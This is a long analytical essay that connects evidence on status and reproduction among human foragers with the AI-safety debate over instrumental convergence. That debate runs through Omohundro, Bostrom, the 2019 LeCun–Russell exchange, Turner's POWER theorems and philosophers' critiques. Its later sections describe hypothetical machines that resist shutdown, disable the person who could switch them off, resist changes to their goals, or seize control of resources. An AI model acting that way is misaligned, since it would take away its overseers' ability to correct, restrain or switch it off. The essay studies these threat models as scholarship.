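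The average correlation between men's status and their reproductive success was 0.19 (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.31), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rise together perfectly. Status therefore accounts for less than 4 per cent of the differences in men's reproductive success, and the rest comes from other things, including luck. But even a small advantage can have a large effect if it lasts for many generations.

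The correlation between men's status and their reproductive success was 0.18 among foragers, 0.17 among people who garden with simple tools and 0.18 among farmers with ploughs. It was 0.29 among herders, but that figure came from only 15 results and didn't differ significantly from the others. The correlation should have been lower among foragers if their precautions against bullies had removed the reproductive advantage of high status, so this is probably the best evidence that they did not.

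The size of the advantage depended more on marriage customs. The correlation with the number of surviving children, the measure closest to what selection works on, was about 0.30 in societies where some men had several wives and 0.19 in monogamous ones.

Other male primates gain much more from rank. The correlation between their dominance rank and mating success was about 0.66, compared with 0.19 for humans. Von Rueden and Jaeggi give the primate figure as 0.80 because they used a transformed scale that stretches large correlations, but the human figure is 0.19 on both scales. The primate studies counted only matings, but the human figure for mating success alone was no higher than 0.20.

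It is much less certain that wanting power helped men have more children. Of the measures of status, only political influence comes close to power, although the results hardly differed between measures. None of these studies measured motives, and a strong, healthy man might have had more influence and more children without wanting power more than other men did. Results also differed between similar societies. Among the Yanomamö of Amazonia, warriors had more surviving children than other men, but this wasn't true among the Waorani, who also lived by gardening in the forest.

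Von Rueden and Jaeggi also warn that a high-status man may owe his success to a lucky combination of genes, which his children won't inherit as a whole. People may instead have inherited a tendency to adjust their ambition to their abilities, so that someone who finds he is strong or clever tries harder for status. Ambition could then run in families because strength does, even if there are no genes for a stronger desire for status.

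### Women, and the period after farming began

All of these figures are for men. Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that women in nonindustrial societies often play an important part in community decisions and in settling quarrels, especially where property passes through the mother's line. The Tsimane researchers describe women's competition for status as less overt than men's but equally important. There is much less evidence that status brings women a reproductive benefit, because no comparable average exists for its effect on how many children they raise.

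The usual reason for expecting men to be more ambitious than women is that a man with several partners can have many more children than any one woman can. The strength of this reason depends on the society. *Bateman's principles and human sex roles* compares 18 populations and reports that men's number of children varied more relative to women's in populations where men could have several wives than in monogamous ones. But among the Aka, foragers in the Central African Republic who are only mildly polygynous, this variation did not differ significantly between men and women.

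Even if power helped only men have more children, women could have inherited the desire for it. Daughters get half their genes from their fathers, so they would also want power unless the relevant genes worked differently in women. This would fit the finding that men and women were equally willing to pay for power over strangers.

Farming allowed a few men to become far more powerful than most foragers could, and sultans and emperors controlled access to large numbers of women. Geneticists have found that reproductive inequality among men seems to have risen sharply as farming spread. They have also traced some common Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, to the lineages of rulers such as Genghis Khan. But a khan's sons inherited his position and herds as well as his Y chromosome. They could have had many children without being unusually ambitious, so these lineages are weak evidence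 that genes for ambition spread.

The evidence on whether farming strengthened selection for status is mixed. *Evolved but Not Fixed*, a review of research on gender roles, reports that men's reproductive success varies more in more stratified societies, while women's does not. Yet *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, which includes 90 human populations, reports roughly the same level of reproductive inequality among foragers, herders and farmers. One likely reason is that many farming societies impose monogamy. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest another reason, that only men at the very top may have gained much. The Y chromosome of one emperor's lineage can become common across a continent even if the average headman has no more reproductive success than a headman among foragers.

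### How equal the societies of the Pleistocene were

Boehm assumed that humans lived in small, mobile bands of equals before they began farming. Singh and Glowacki (2022) think in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene* that this was only one way of life among many. They argue that some people in that period (about 129,000 to 11,500 years ago) lived in large, settled communities with inherited rank.

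They object to treating recent foragers as representative of past ones, because farmers and states had already changed how recent foragers lived. Early reports suggest that the !Kung, for example, had hereditary leaders until Bantu-speaking herders moved into their area in the 1920s. People regarded these leaders as the owners of the waterholes, and visitors were supposed to ask permission before taking water. Farmers and industrial societies had also long ago occupied the great river valleys, where foragers would have found plenty to eat.

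Foragers who had such places to themselves sometimes developed steep hierarchies. The Calusa of southern Florida lived mainly on fish and other aquatic food when the Spanish met them in the 1500s. A hereditary ruler governed their 50 to 60 villages, collected tribute and supported full-time soldiers. Singh and Glowacki list foragers in 34 regions who were at least partly settled. They also identify 27 African sites, between about 130,000 and 40,000 years old, where people lived on dense and dependable resources such as shellfish. If rich fishing grounds produced chiefs in Florida, they may have done so in Africa as well.

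The evidence for ancient settlements is considerably better than the evidence for ancient chiefs. Only half of the 34 examples show inequality, and only two of those began before the Pleistocene ended. Of the eight African examples, one shows inequality, and it is at most 4,500 years old. At the 27 older African sites, archaeologists have found evidence of what people ate, and Singh and Glowacki infer from it how they might have lived. Elaborate graves in Europe suggest rank, but most are less than 35,000 years old and their meaning is disputed. Singh and Glowacki reply that few archaeologists have worked in Africa, and that the sea has risen about 120 metres since the coldest part of the last ice age, covering the places they would most like to excavate.

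Hierarchical societies could have influenced human evolution even if they were rare. Singh and Glowacki imagine a land divided into 500 equal patches, where 499 have the population density of the !Kung and one has that of the most crowded foragers of New Guinea. That one patch would hold about a quarter of the population. If ambition improved reproductive success there, selection for it could have been substantial even though egalitarian bands occupied almost all the land.

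People in egalitarian bands may still try to dominate one another partly because their ancestors lived in several kinds of society. A desire for dominance might have been dangerous in the desert but valuable on the coast. If so, selection should have favoured people who could tell which kind of society they were in. Wengrow and Graeber, in *Farewell to the childhood of man*, propose that the same people deliberately alternated between hierarchy and equality, often with the seasons. Somebody who tried to rule all year round would have done badly in such a group. It would have been better to want power mainly when there was a good chance of getting and keeping it. Singh and Glowacki also expect flexible mechanisms of this kind.

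### How fast selection could have worked

A short calculation can indicate whether such weak advantages could have produced a drive in the time available. The correlation of 0.19 between status and reproductive success comes from the meta-analysis. The other inputs are illustrative assumptions: a correlation of 0.3 between wanting status and having it, a heritability of 0.3 for that desire, and a coefficient of variation in fitness of 0.8. This coefficient is the standard deviation of people's number of surviving children divided by the average, so if people had two surviving children on average, the standard deviation would be 1.6.

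If the desire affects reproduction only by raising status, its correlation with reproductive success is the product of the two correlations:

0.3 × 0.19 = 0.057

Multiplying this by the variation in fitness gives the difference between the average parent and the average person, if we count each parent once for every surviving child:

0.057 × 0.8 = 0.046

So the average parent wants status slightly more than the average person does, by 0.046 standard deviations. Only the heritable part of this difference reaches the children:

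0.046 × 0.3 = 0.014

The average desire for power therefore rises by about 0.014 standard deviations per generation. If the desire helps only men to have children, the rise is half as large, about 0.007, because only fathers have a stronger desire than average.

At the higher rate, the average would rise by one standard deviation in about 73 generations, or roughly 2,000 years if a generation lasts 28 years. At the lower rate, it would take about 4,000 years. Even the time since farming began is more than long enough for either.

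At the higher rate, selection over the whole Late Pleistocene would have raised the desire for power by more than 50 standard deviations. An equivalent change in height would have made people over three metres taller. This is implausibly large, so if the inputs are roughly right, something must have stopped or reversed the selection for most of that time.

The harm that ambition brought a man could easily have cancelled its reproductive advantage. With these inputs, a man one standard deviation more ambitious than average has about 4.6 per cent more surviving children. He would lose that whole advantage if his ambition also made him about 9 percentage points more likely to be killed when he had had half of his children. The punishments Boehm described could have had such an effect, as could injuries in fights or the loss of friends who would have shared their meat. The 0.19 may leave out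 some of this harm, because a man whose band killed him or drove him away is less likely to be there when an anthropologist counts his children.

Changing conditions could also have cancelled the effect. If ambitious people had more surviving children than others for fifty generations on a rich coast, and fewer by the same margin for the next fifty in a desert, average ambition would end up about where it began. Or a moderate desire for power might have been best for reproduction, in which case selection would have strengthened the desire to that level and then kept it there.

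The result is also sensitive to the guesses. If the correlation between wanting status and having it were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the response would be a third as large. If some of the 0.19 is due to health or strength, the response would be smaller still. The calculation makes it credible that selection could have built a drive for status out of small advantages, but it doesn't show that selection did so.

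### Other explanations of the drive's strength

Selection might have favoured a broader desire, for control over one's own life. In the experiments, most people cared more about keeping others out of their affairs than about deciding what happened to somebody else. Foragers seem to feel the same way, and Boehm thought that nomadic foragers everywhere were almost obsessively concerned with being free from other people's authority. This desire would have been much safer than a desire to rule, since a band that executes bullies has no reason to punish a man who merely refuses to take orders. It can also lead to power over others, because one way to avoid taking orders is to be the person who gives them. But it doesn't easily explain why a shaman would use his position to demand other men's wives, so some people apparently want more than to be left alone.

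The desire to dominate may also be much older than humanity. Boehm later argued that humans are as inclined to hierarchy as the other African apes, so their common ancestor, which lived 5 to 7 million years ago, probably was too. High rank increases reproductive success far more for other male primates than for men, so selection for dominance could have been strong long before anyone lived as a forager. This explanation is still evolutionary, but it makes the variety of problems that humans faced much less important. Anyone who accepts it must also explain why the desire survived so many generations of punishment. Perhaps Singh and Glowacki are right that there were always some places where it was an advantage.

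Cultural learning could account for much of the variation between societies. If people copy those who succeed, as Henrich and Gil-White proposed, then children who grow up among admired conquerors will want to conquer, and children who see boastful hunters mocked will learn to play down their own catches. An inherited tendency to copy successful people would be enough to produce these differences, without an inherited desire for power. But copying doesn't explain why some people try to dominate even where nobody admires it. They might have discovered for themselves that bullying works, as a child may discover that tantrums do, and the studies of foragers can't rule this out.

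Modern institutions can make a moderate desire for power look much stronger than it is. An overbearing leader in a band doesn't control the local food supply, and his followers can leave or kill him. The head of a large company receives a salary and a pension, can dismiss people who need their wages, and has police to protect him from violence. The same desire will therefore take him much further than it would have taken his ancestors. Companies and political parties also promote people who compete for promotion, so the people we see in power are probably more ambitious than most. These effects can explain much of the power-seeking around us without a particularly strong drive in the average person, but they don't explain where the drive came from.

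These explanations are compatible. Humans could have inherited a liking for dominance from earlier apes, kept it at moderate strength because it sometimes increased reproductive success, learned from their neighbours what to use it for, and then built institutions that rewarded it. The evidence from ancestral societies fits that combination at least as well as it fits a powerful drive that evolved in humans alone.

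### Having more children and coping with more problems

Power could have brought people more children without making them better at solving many kinds of problems. A peacock's tail, for example, attracts mates but doesn't help him find water. For men, status may have worked partly in this way. UC Santa Barbara, in a news release on research among the Tsimane, reported that high-status men had more surviving children mainly because they married younger wives and found more allies. Marrying a younger wife need not make a man better at solving other problems. Popularity can have a similar effect even where there is little wealth to accumulate. *Polygyny without wealth* found that among the BaYaka, a foraging people of Central Africa, men were more likely to have several wives if others often chose them in a gift-giving game.

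Allies, by contrast, can help with problems that nobody foresaw. In many nonindustrial societies, a man's status is roughly the number of allies he has, and they help him in quarrels, illness and food shortages. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that status may work increasingly like insurance as men grow older. This comes closest to the idea that people evolved to want power because it was useful for almost everything, which the argument linking general competence to a drive for power requires.

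If status worked mainly as insurance, it should help children survive as well as increase births. In the meta-analysis, its correlation with child survival was only about 0.08 in polygynous societies and 0.01 in monogamous ones, much lower than its correlation with the number of births. But parents in these societies can do little about many of the illnesses that kill children, and when a band shares its meat, the children of low-status men eat too. A better test would compare high-status and low-status families in the same drought or epidemic, and follow their children long enough to see who survived.

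## Whether a machine needs an evolved drive to seek power: the dispute from 2008

If people want power only because evolution gave them a liking for it, a machine, which did not evolve, might have no interest in power. But Ruth could seek the village leadership just to get a well, without enjoying it, and since 2008 several researchers have argued that a capable machine would likewise seek power as a means to its goals.

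The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example was a robot whose only goal is to win chess games, and which has been given no fear of death or love of money. It can't win games while unplugged, so if it can foresee being unplugged, it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire computing power, which would improve its play, and money, which would buy chess books and lessons. And it has a reason to stop its owner from making it care about checkers too, since it would then play less chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro added that such a robot might kill a person who kept trying to unplug it, because nothing in its goal counts against murder.

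Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The robot's motive is instrumental. It seeks money because money helps it win at chess, not because it likes power for its own sake. Omohundro never claimed that harmful behaviour was inevitable. He wanted engineers to give machines cooperative goals, and societies to restrain machines with laws, as they restrain people.

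In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an inner urge that willpower can sometimes resist. Most people who file tax returns do so to avoid trouble, but we would not normally say they have a drive to file them.

Bostrom defended two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only final goal might be to count grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples, all forms of power in the broad sense, were staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

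Bostrom also described exceptions. Software that can copy itself may not value the survival of any particular copy. An agent that has no easy way to gather or use extra resources may not find them worth having, and strong rivals may already have taken everything within its reach. But Bostrom did not expect a machine to stop early just because it had nobody to impress. He argued that although people accumulate far more than they need largely to gain status, mates and influence, a machine with advanced technology could turn almost any matter or energy to its own purpose, whatever that was, or use it to build defences.

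Omohundro's claim was broader, since he expected the drives in advanced AI systems "of any design". Part of his case was that inconsistent agents waste resources. In the transcript of *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), his example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps driving in a circle. He expected a machine that could improve itself to remove such flaws until it behaved like the rational agent of economic theory. But removing them takes effort, and Bostrom observed that an agent has little reason to bother if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies. So the argument is strongest for a machine that already plans consistently towards a goal, and we can't assume that every capable machine will do so.

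### How an agent could seek power without liking it

Suppose Ruth's village gives a machine the job of keeping the water tank full every morning for ten years. The machine can predict the results of its actions, and it chooses those it expects to keep the tank full on the most mornings. If the villagers control the electricity, they will sometimes turn off the pump to run the mill, and the tank will be full on 90 per cent of mornings. That would rise to 99 per cent if the machine controlled the electricity, so it tries to take control.

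The machine doesn't enjoy control or resent the villagers. If somebody laid a pipe that filled the tank without electricity, the machine would have no further reason to control the supply.

But the machine would try to take control only under several conditions. The job has to last long enough to make taking control worthwhile. The machine has to foresee the benefit and be able to take over without too much effort or risk. It must also have no other goal, such as respecting the villagers' wishes, that outweighs the extra full tanks. The later dispute was largely about how often all these conditions would hold.

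### The charge that people project themselves onto machines

The psychologist Steven Pinker has accused people who fear an AI takeover of projecting a dominating male psychology onto intelligence. He sees intelligence as the ability to find means to a goal, and ruling others as only one of the goals it could serve. If ambitious men expect anything cleverer than they are to be even more ambitious, they are generalizing from themselves.

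The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, gave a biological version of this argument in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight for dominance but don't make it want to dominate. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain rank and reproduce, so we are used to seeing intelligence and ambition together. Natural selection also gave animals the instinct to survive. Machines didn't go through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun thought a machine's intelligence could serve whatever goals people set.

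Zador and LeCun's best evidence comes from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. If the two sexes are about equally intelligent, intelligence can't explain the difference. Zador and LeCun suggested that testosterone explains it better.

This is a good reason to reject the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine must want to rule, but Bostrom rejected that idea too. He began his paper by warning against attributing human motives to machines, and borrowed an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old science-fiction magazines showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, as though aliens would be attracted to women the way human men are. The claim that intelligence doesn't determine goals is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.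 Unlike Zador and LeCun, he thought a machine with harmless goals could still have reasons to acquire power.

Alex Turner, who later led the main attempt to formalise those reasons, criticised the article's subtitle in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*. The subtitle said that AI never needed to evolve and "so" didn't develop the survival instinct. But even if evolution produces a survival instinct, that doesn't mean nothing else can. Turner thought the article did raise the good question of why people, who choose a machine's objective, would have to choose one that encourages it to seek power.

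### The exchange of 2019

When LeCun shared the article on Facebook in September 2019, other researchers replied at length. The forum LessWrong has a transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagined a simple world in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. However small the risk from the person, the best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that the robot needs no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power to do this.

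Zador questioned whether disabling the person was the best plan, since in reality others might retaliate, or people might build robots to protect themselves. Russell replied that it was the best plan in the world he had defined.

Both could be right, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the person will switch off the robot before it delivers the coffee. In Russell's world, pressing the button removes this risk and has no downside, so the robot should press it. Now suppose that pressing it carries a 10 per cent chance that other people will stop the robot. Pressing the button then lowers the chance of coffee from 98 per cent to 90 per cent, so the robot should leave the person alone.

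Russell's example therefore proves that an agent can have a reason to disable someone without any urge to dominate, but it doesn't show how often real agents will have such a reason. Zador's reply is somewhat reassuring only while people can still punish the robot. He added that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

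One of LeCun's replies was that the robot has no more reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is right, and it is what we would expect of an instrumental motive, but it helps only with jobs that end. Even a job that looks finite may not end. Bostrom had imagined a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and which keeps gathering resources to recheck the count. It would continue as long as checking had no downside and no other action served its goal better, so a modest penalty for checking would be enough to stop it.

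LeCun's main reply was that designers would have to be remarkably stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He pointed out that nobody builds cars without brakes. If a safeguard failed, people could add new terms to the machine's objective or build a second machine to defeat the first. He thought machines would be much easier to control than people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas laws and education can influence people only from outside.

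This reply is compatible with Omohundro's definition of a drive as a tendency that is present unless somebody counteracts it. LeCun and Omohundro disagreed about how hard it would be to counteract. LeCun's plan relies on people being able to correct the machine's objective later, but Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to resist correction. So the first safeguards may need to be good enough that the machine will accept later ones.

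Russell argued that people already put wrong objectives into powerful systems. When LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped choosing content to maximise clicks several years earlier, Russell took this as proof that Facebook had started with the wrong objective. LeCun thought it was an ordinary case of people noticing a bad effect and correcting it. The example supports both of them, because Facebook did make the mistake but could correct it because the system had no way to stop it.

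Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, thought the question was whether people could handle the gap between a machine's objective and human values. He suspected that Zador and LeCun would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, but that Russell would not. He also worried that someone might release a dangerous machine out of greed or stupidity, even if others knew how to build a safe one.

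LeCun also argued that subgoals influence behaviour much less than built-in objectives do. He asked why, if this were wrong, orangutans don't try to dominate one another. But orangutans mostly live alone, so they have much less to gain from ruling others than social animals do. They may also be poor at making long plans. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about a machine that plans well and has much to gain from control.

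The participants were often answering different questions. Zador and LeCun's Scientific American article was about whether intelligence brings a desire to dominate. Russell's coffee robot example was about whether an agent without that desire could still have a reason to disable someone. LeCun's replies were mostly about whether engineers could prevent this. So one can agree with LeCun about intelligence and safeguards, and also with Russell about the robot. Turner thought they should have been discussing how likely it is that seeking power is a machine's best plan, or that the machine learns to seek power, given its surroundings and what we know about its objective.

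LeCun has kept to his position. In 2022 he proposed a design for autonomous machines in which engineers fix some objectives and training shapes others, much as he had suggested in the exchange. In a public debate the following year, Bengio defended the claim that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

LeCun also said in 2019 that almost no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained systems in advance, and the systems then did their task without considering the objective. This is much less reassuring now, because by 2025 Tarsney described systems in which a person states an objective, a language model makes a plan, and software carries it out and adjusts it as results come in.

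Yudkowsky and Nate Soares responded to the evolutionary argument on the website for their book about the dangers of AI, in *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*. They see a survival instinct as one way of doing the work of staying alive. A robot that has to cross a road to fetch coffee must do the same work to avoid being destroyed by a truck, but it can do it by planning. In their view, "the danger arises from the work, not from the reason the work is done". They compare this to a chess program, which can win without feeling competitive.

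This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine is safe just because it lacks an instinct for power. But a machine's reason for seeking control still matters, because a machine that liked control might keep it after finishing its task.

### A measure of power

Turner and colleagues wanted to know whether the expectation that machines would seek power was only a projection of human psychology. They used Markov decision processes, which are models of an agent that moves between situations, called states, by choosing actions. They defined the power that a state gives the agent as

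POWER(s,γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is the state the agent is in.
- R is a reward function, which gives every state a number and stands for the agent's goal. R(s) is the reward for being in s.
- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. A reward one step from now counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much, and so on. A patient agent has a γ close to 1.
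- V*(s) is the largest total of discounted reward that the agent can expect from s onwards, if it acts as well as possible for the goal R.
- E is the average over all the goals the agent might have, weighted by their probabilities.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction at the front, (1−γ)/γ, turns the total into an average per step, because the weights on future rewards, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1−γ).

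Suppose a robot can enter either of two halls. The first has one room and the second has three. The robot must go straight from the hall into a room, which it can never leave. Each room's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, so that the weights on future rewards add up to 9.

In the first hall, the robot has to take whatever reward the single room offers, which is 1/2 on average. Its expected future reward is 9 × 1/2 = 4.5. Multiplying this by the fraction at the front of the formula, 1/9, gives the hall a POWER of 0.5.

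In the second hall, the robot can choose the best of three rooms. The chance that all three rewards are below some number x is x³, so the highest is 3/4 on average. The expected future reward is 9 × 3/4 = 6.75, which gives this hall a POWER of 0.75. The robot doesn't value having three rooms and will use only one, but with three to choose from, it is more likely to find one that suits its goal.

Suppose the single room stands for being switched off for good, and each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best. If the robot is patient enough to ignore the rewards of the halls, avoiding shutdown is the best plan for three goals out of four.

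The theorems are more general than this, and they don't require every reward to be equally likely. Suppose the robot's goal gives a reward of 1 for being off and 0 for everything else. This robot will switch itself off. But if we move the reward of 1 to any of the three rooms, the robot will avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved that whenever one state's options include a copy of another's, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards make the first state more powerful than the second as the reverse. Under some further conditions, moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be the best action. This is what they mean by saying that "most" reward functions make it optimal to seek power.

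### What the theorems assume

The main results are about optimal policies, under which the agent always takes the best possible action for its goal. No real agent can do this in a complicated world. Turner and colleagues relaxed the assumption in an appendix, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the theory to the policies that systems learn in practice.

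The measure also depends on which goals we think the agent might have. If we are certain that it wants only to be off, then being off gives it the most POWER. Counting rearrangements avoids picking one set of probabilities, but we can use the count to judge a particular machine only if we have little idea which arrangement its makers will produce.

Turner later came to think it was a mistake to treat a reward function as the goal of a system trained on it. Even if seeking power would earn the most reward, a trained system might not have learned to do it.

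Tarsney removed some of these restrictions. In his model the agent can rank final outcomes in any order, and he represents our ignorance of its goals with a probability distribution that favours no outcome and rules out no goal. Power is still useful for most goals in this model. But he has to assume that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it consistently picks the option with the best average result, judged by its own goals. He calls this a substantive assumption, and he doubts the argument that training would force every sufficiently capable agent to satisfy it.

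### Objections from philosophers

Thorstad thinks people fail to distinguish between three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power. The strongest is that they are likely to pursue so much of it that humanity would permanently lose control. Only the strongest claim supports fears of catastrophe, and he argues that nobody has established it.

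He has a point about the theorems. The robot in the two halls is alone in its world, so it can't take anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would tend to gather resources to the detriment of others, but they didn't prove it.

Thorstad also objects to the counting of goals. In the example, avoiding shutdown was best for three goals out of four because the off state was one room and there were three others. Suppose we replace the off state with a hall of ten rooms, and in each room the robot counts a different sheep forever. One of these ten rooms is now best for ten goals out of thirteen, and the hall has a POWER of 10/11, or about 0.91. If the count is a good guide, we can make machines safe by adding rooms like these, an arrangement that Thorstad calls Dreamland. One could reply that any sensible machine would see that the ten rooms are practically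 the same, but if that makes the count a bad guide here, the original count was no better.

This is a serious problem for the counting argument, but less so for Omohundro's. A robot whose goal is to deliver coffee can't do so while it is counting sheep, however many sheep there are. It avoids both Dreamland and shutdown because it could deliver no coffee in either. But this reasoning assumes that the machine's goal concerns the outside world and that it will still have work to do there, so it no longer supports a claim about most possible goals.

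Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, and rearranging them on paper doesn't change what it does. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the two values gives a man who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that man. Similarly, if designers train a machine to accept shutdown, many rearrangements of its values might make it resist, but there may be little chance that training would have produced any of them.

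The best reply is that the count was meant for cases in which we don't know what training has produced, so the dispute depends on how much we know. Thorstad thinks that modern systems have a reasonable grasp of what people want. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and it refused on moral grounds. This is useful evidence against the assumption that people must give a machine its goal as a formula that leaves out everything else. But it is one answer to a hypothetical question, and it doesn't show how a machine would act if it had a real opportunity and nobody had mentioned the tumours.

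J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, accepts that some convergent instrumental goals exist but doubts that power is one of them. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open but doesn't think this gives them a reason to disempower humans. An agent might have fewer options without people to deal with. It might also prefer a course that offers more options without working to keep those options available.

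The first point is a stronger argument against the fear that a machine would kill everyone than against the fear that it would rule them, because a ruler can still make deals with its subjects. The second point is right that choosing an option differs from guarding it.

Tarsney agrees with these critics that instrumental convergence may not let us predict much. But he thinks it lets us predict more about agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about whichever outcome it liked best, so no other position could serve its goals better, whatever they are. This suggests the argument is stronger the harder a machine is for people to restrain. It doesn't establish how likely anyone is to build a machine that people can't easily restrain, or whether the machine's other values would keep it from seeking power.

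The philosopher Maarten Boudry returned to the evolutionary objection in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills its crew when they plan to disconnect it and pleads for its life when the last astronaut takes it apart. Boudry argues that we shouldn't expect machines to develop instincts for selfishness and self-preservation unless we let them evolve by blind natural selection. He and Simon Friederich think that current AI development is more like the breeding of domestic animals. If he is right, we have no reason to expect a machine to fear death as HAL seems to. But a machine without that fear could still prevent its own shutdown in order to finish a job, which requires only a goal and some foresight.

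### What follows if machines have no evolved drive

If machines have no evolved drive for power, we shouldn't expect them to resent taking orders, enjoy admiration, or keep gathering power they have no use for. Many stories about rebellious machines rely on motives like these, and Pinker, Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence alone doesn't produce them.

That does not weaken the instrumental argument, which never relied on such a drive. A critic of that argument has to show that a machine's goals won't make power worth pursuing, that the machine won't recognize that power would help it, that other values will hold it back, or that people will be able to stop it. These are claims about how people build and supervise machines, and we can learn little about them from human evolution. Training might also produce a liking for power in a machine that has no evolved drive for it, as Ngo suggested.

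The instrumental argument also makes the human drive harder to explain. If an agent that reasons well will seek power whenever power is useful, it gains nothing from liking power for its own sake, and it may lose something by holding on to power for too long. Natural selection would therefore not have favored such a liking in our ancestors if they had reasoned as well as the agents in the theorems. But they didn't, and someone who can't foresee next year's drought may do better by liking power than by calculating its uses badly.

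## The argument that general competence required a drive for power, 2019–2020

If a liking for power can make up for poor foresight, it should be most useful to a creature, such as a human, that meets many kinds of problems and can't tell which will come next. This suggests a stronger argument than the claim that power was useful to our ancestors. Perhaps they could not have become competent at so many things without wanting power. If so, a machine built to have the same breadth of competence might also come to want it.

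Nobody seems to have stated this whole argument in print by 2020. Parts of it appear in a 2019 interview with the AI researcher Rohin Shah and in Ngo's 2020 work, but neither researcher combined them, so the full argument is a reconstruction.

### Rules of thumb instead of a single goal

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, interviewed Shah while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he made the extremely rough guess that there was a 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would not drive humans extinct by working against them, even if people concerned about the long-term future made no extra effort. He thought so mainly because he expected AI to improve gradually, which would give researchers time to correct their mistakes.

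Another of Shah's reasons was that he thought training gives a system a collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, that have tended to go with high reward. The system follows these without working out what would earn the most reward. He didn't think it divided into an objective and an intelligence that can pursue any objective. The usual arguments for danger describe a machine divided in this way, in which the intelligence pursues a wrong objective with disastrous results.

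The machine that looks after the village's water tank might have learned to run the pump at night and to top up the tank before the mill starts. These rules would keep the tank full on most mornings without leading the machine to take control of the electricity. But it might also have learned to take control of any switch within reach, because that usually helped in training, and it would then gather power without planning to.

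Later in the interview, Shah said that humans "kind of sort of pursued convergent instrumental sub-goals, but not really", referring to the subgoals that Omohundro and Bostrom expected of capable agents. One can persuade people to adopt different goals, and they often change goals anyway. This made him less confident in the arguments for danger, but he didn't treat it as proof of safety. He agreed with an interviewer that a human with a great deal of power could be dangerous without maximising anything. One could also draw a gloomier conclusion, since a bad goal would be harder to find and remove if it were mixed up with everything else the machine had learned.

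Shah expected advanced systems to do more than follow fixed rules. He imagined a search through computer programs for one that plays tic-tac-toe well. At first the search finds programs that follow rules, such as taking the centre square if it is empty or blocking an opponent who has two in a row. Eventually it finds a program that looks ahead through every possible game and never loses. He thought evolution had produced humans in a similar way. A creature can't reproduce very successfully by following rules alone, so evolution produced one that could work out how to get things that usually go with reproduction.

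He also thought people became so versatile because evolution had to produce creatures that could cope with a very complicated environment, where others competed for the same resources. This is one part of the generality argument, but he did not say that such creatures needed to want power.

He doubted that evolution had built much into the human brain. A baby could learn that space has three dimensions by moving around and handling things, for example. If he was right, we should be slower to assume that any human trait is inborn. But he was talking mainly about knowledge. A baby who learned everything about the world from experience would still need some inherited wants to get started, and a liking for having an effect on things could be one of them.

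### Three ways to end up with power

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo distinguished three ways machines could end up with power. They might seek it as a means to other goals, want it for its own sake, or gain it without aiming for it, perhaps because people gave it to them.

In Ruth's village, for example, a machine with no interest in electricity might end up running the supply because the villagers were tired of arguing about it. Ngo's own example of power that a machine gains without seeking it was a system that plays the stock market very well but doesn't understand how this affects society.

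Earlier debate was mostly about power as a means to other goals. Ngo thought wanting power for its own sake was also important, although nobody had explored it in much depth. One reason to take this possibility seriously is that it requires little of the machine.

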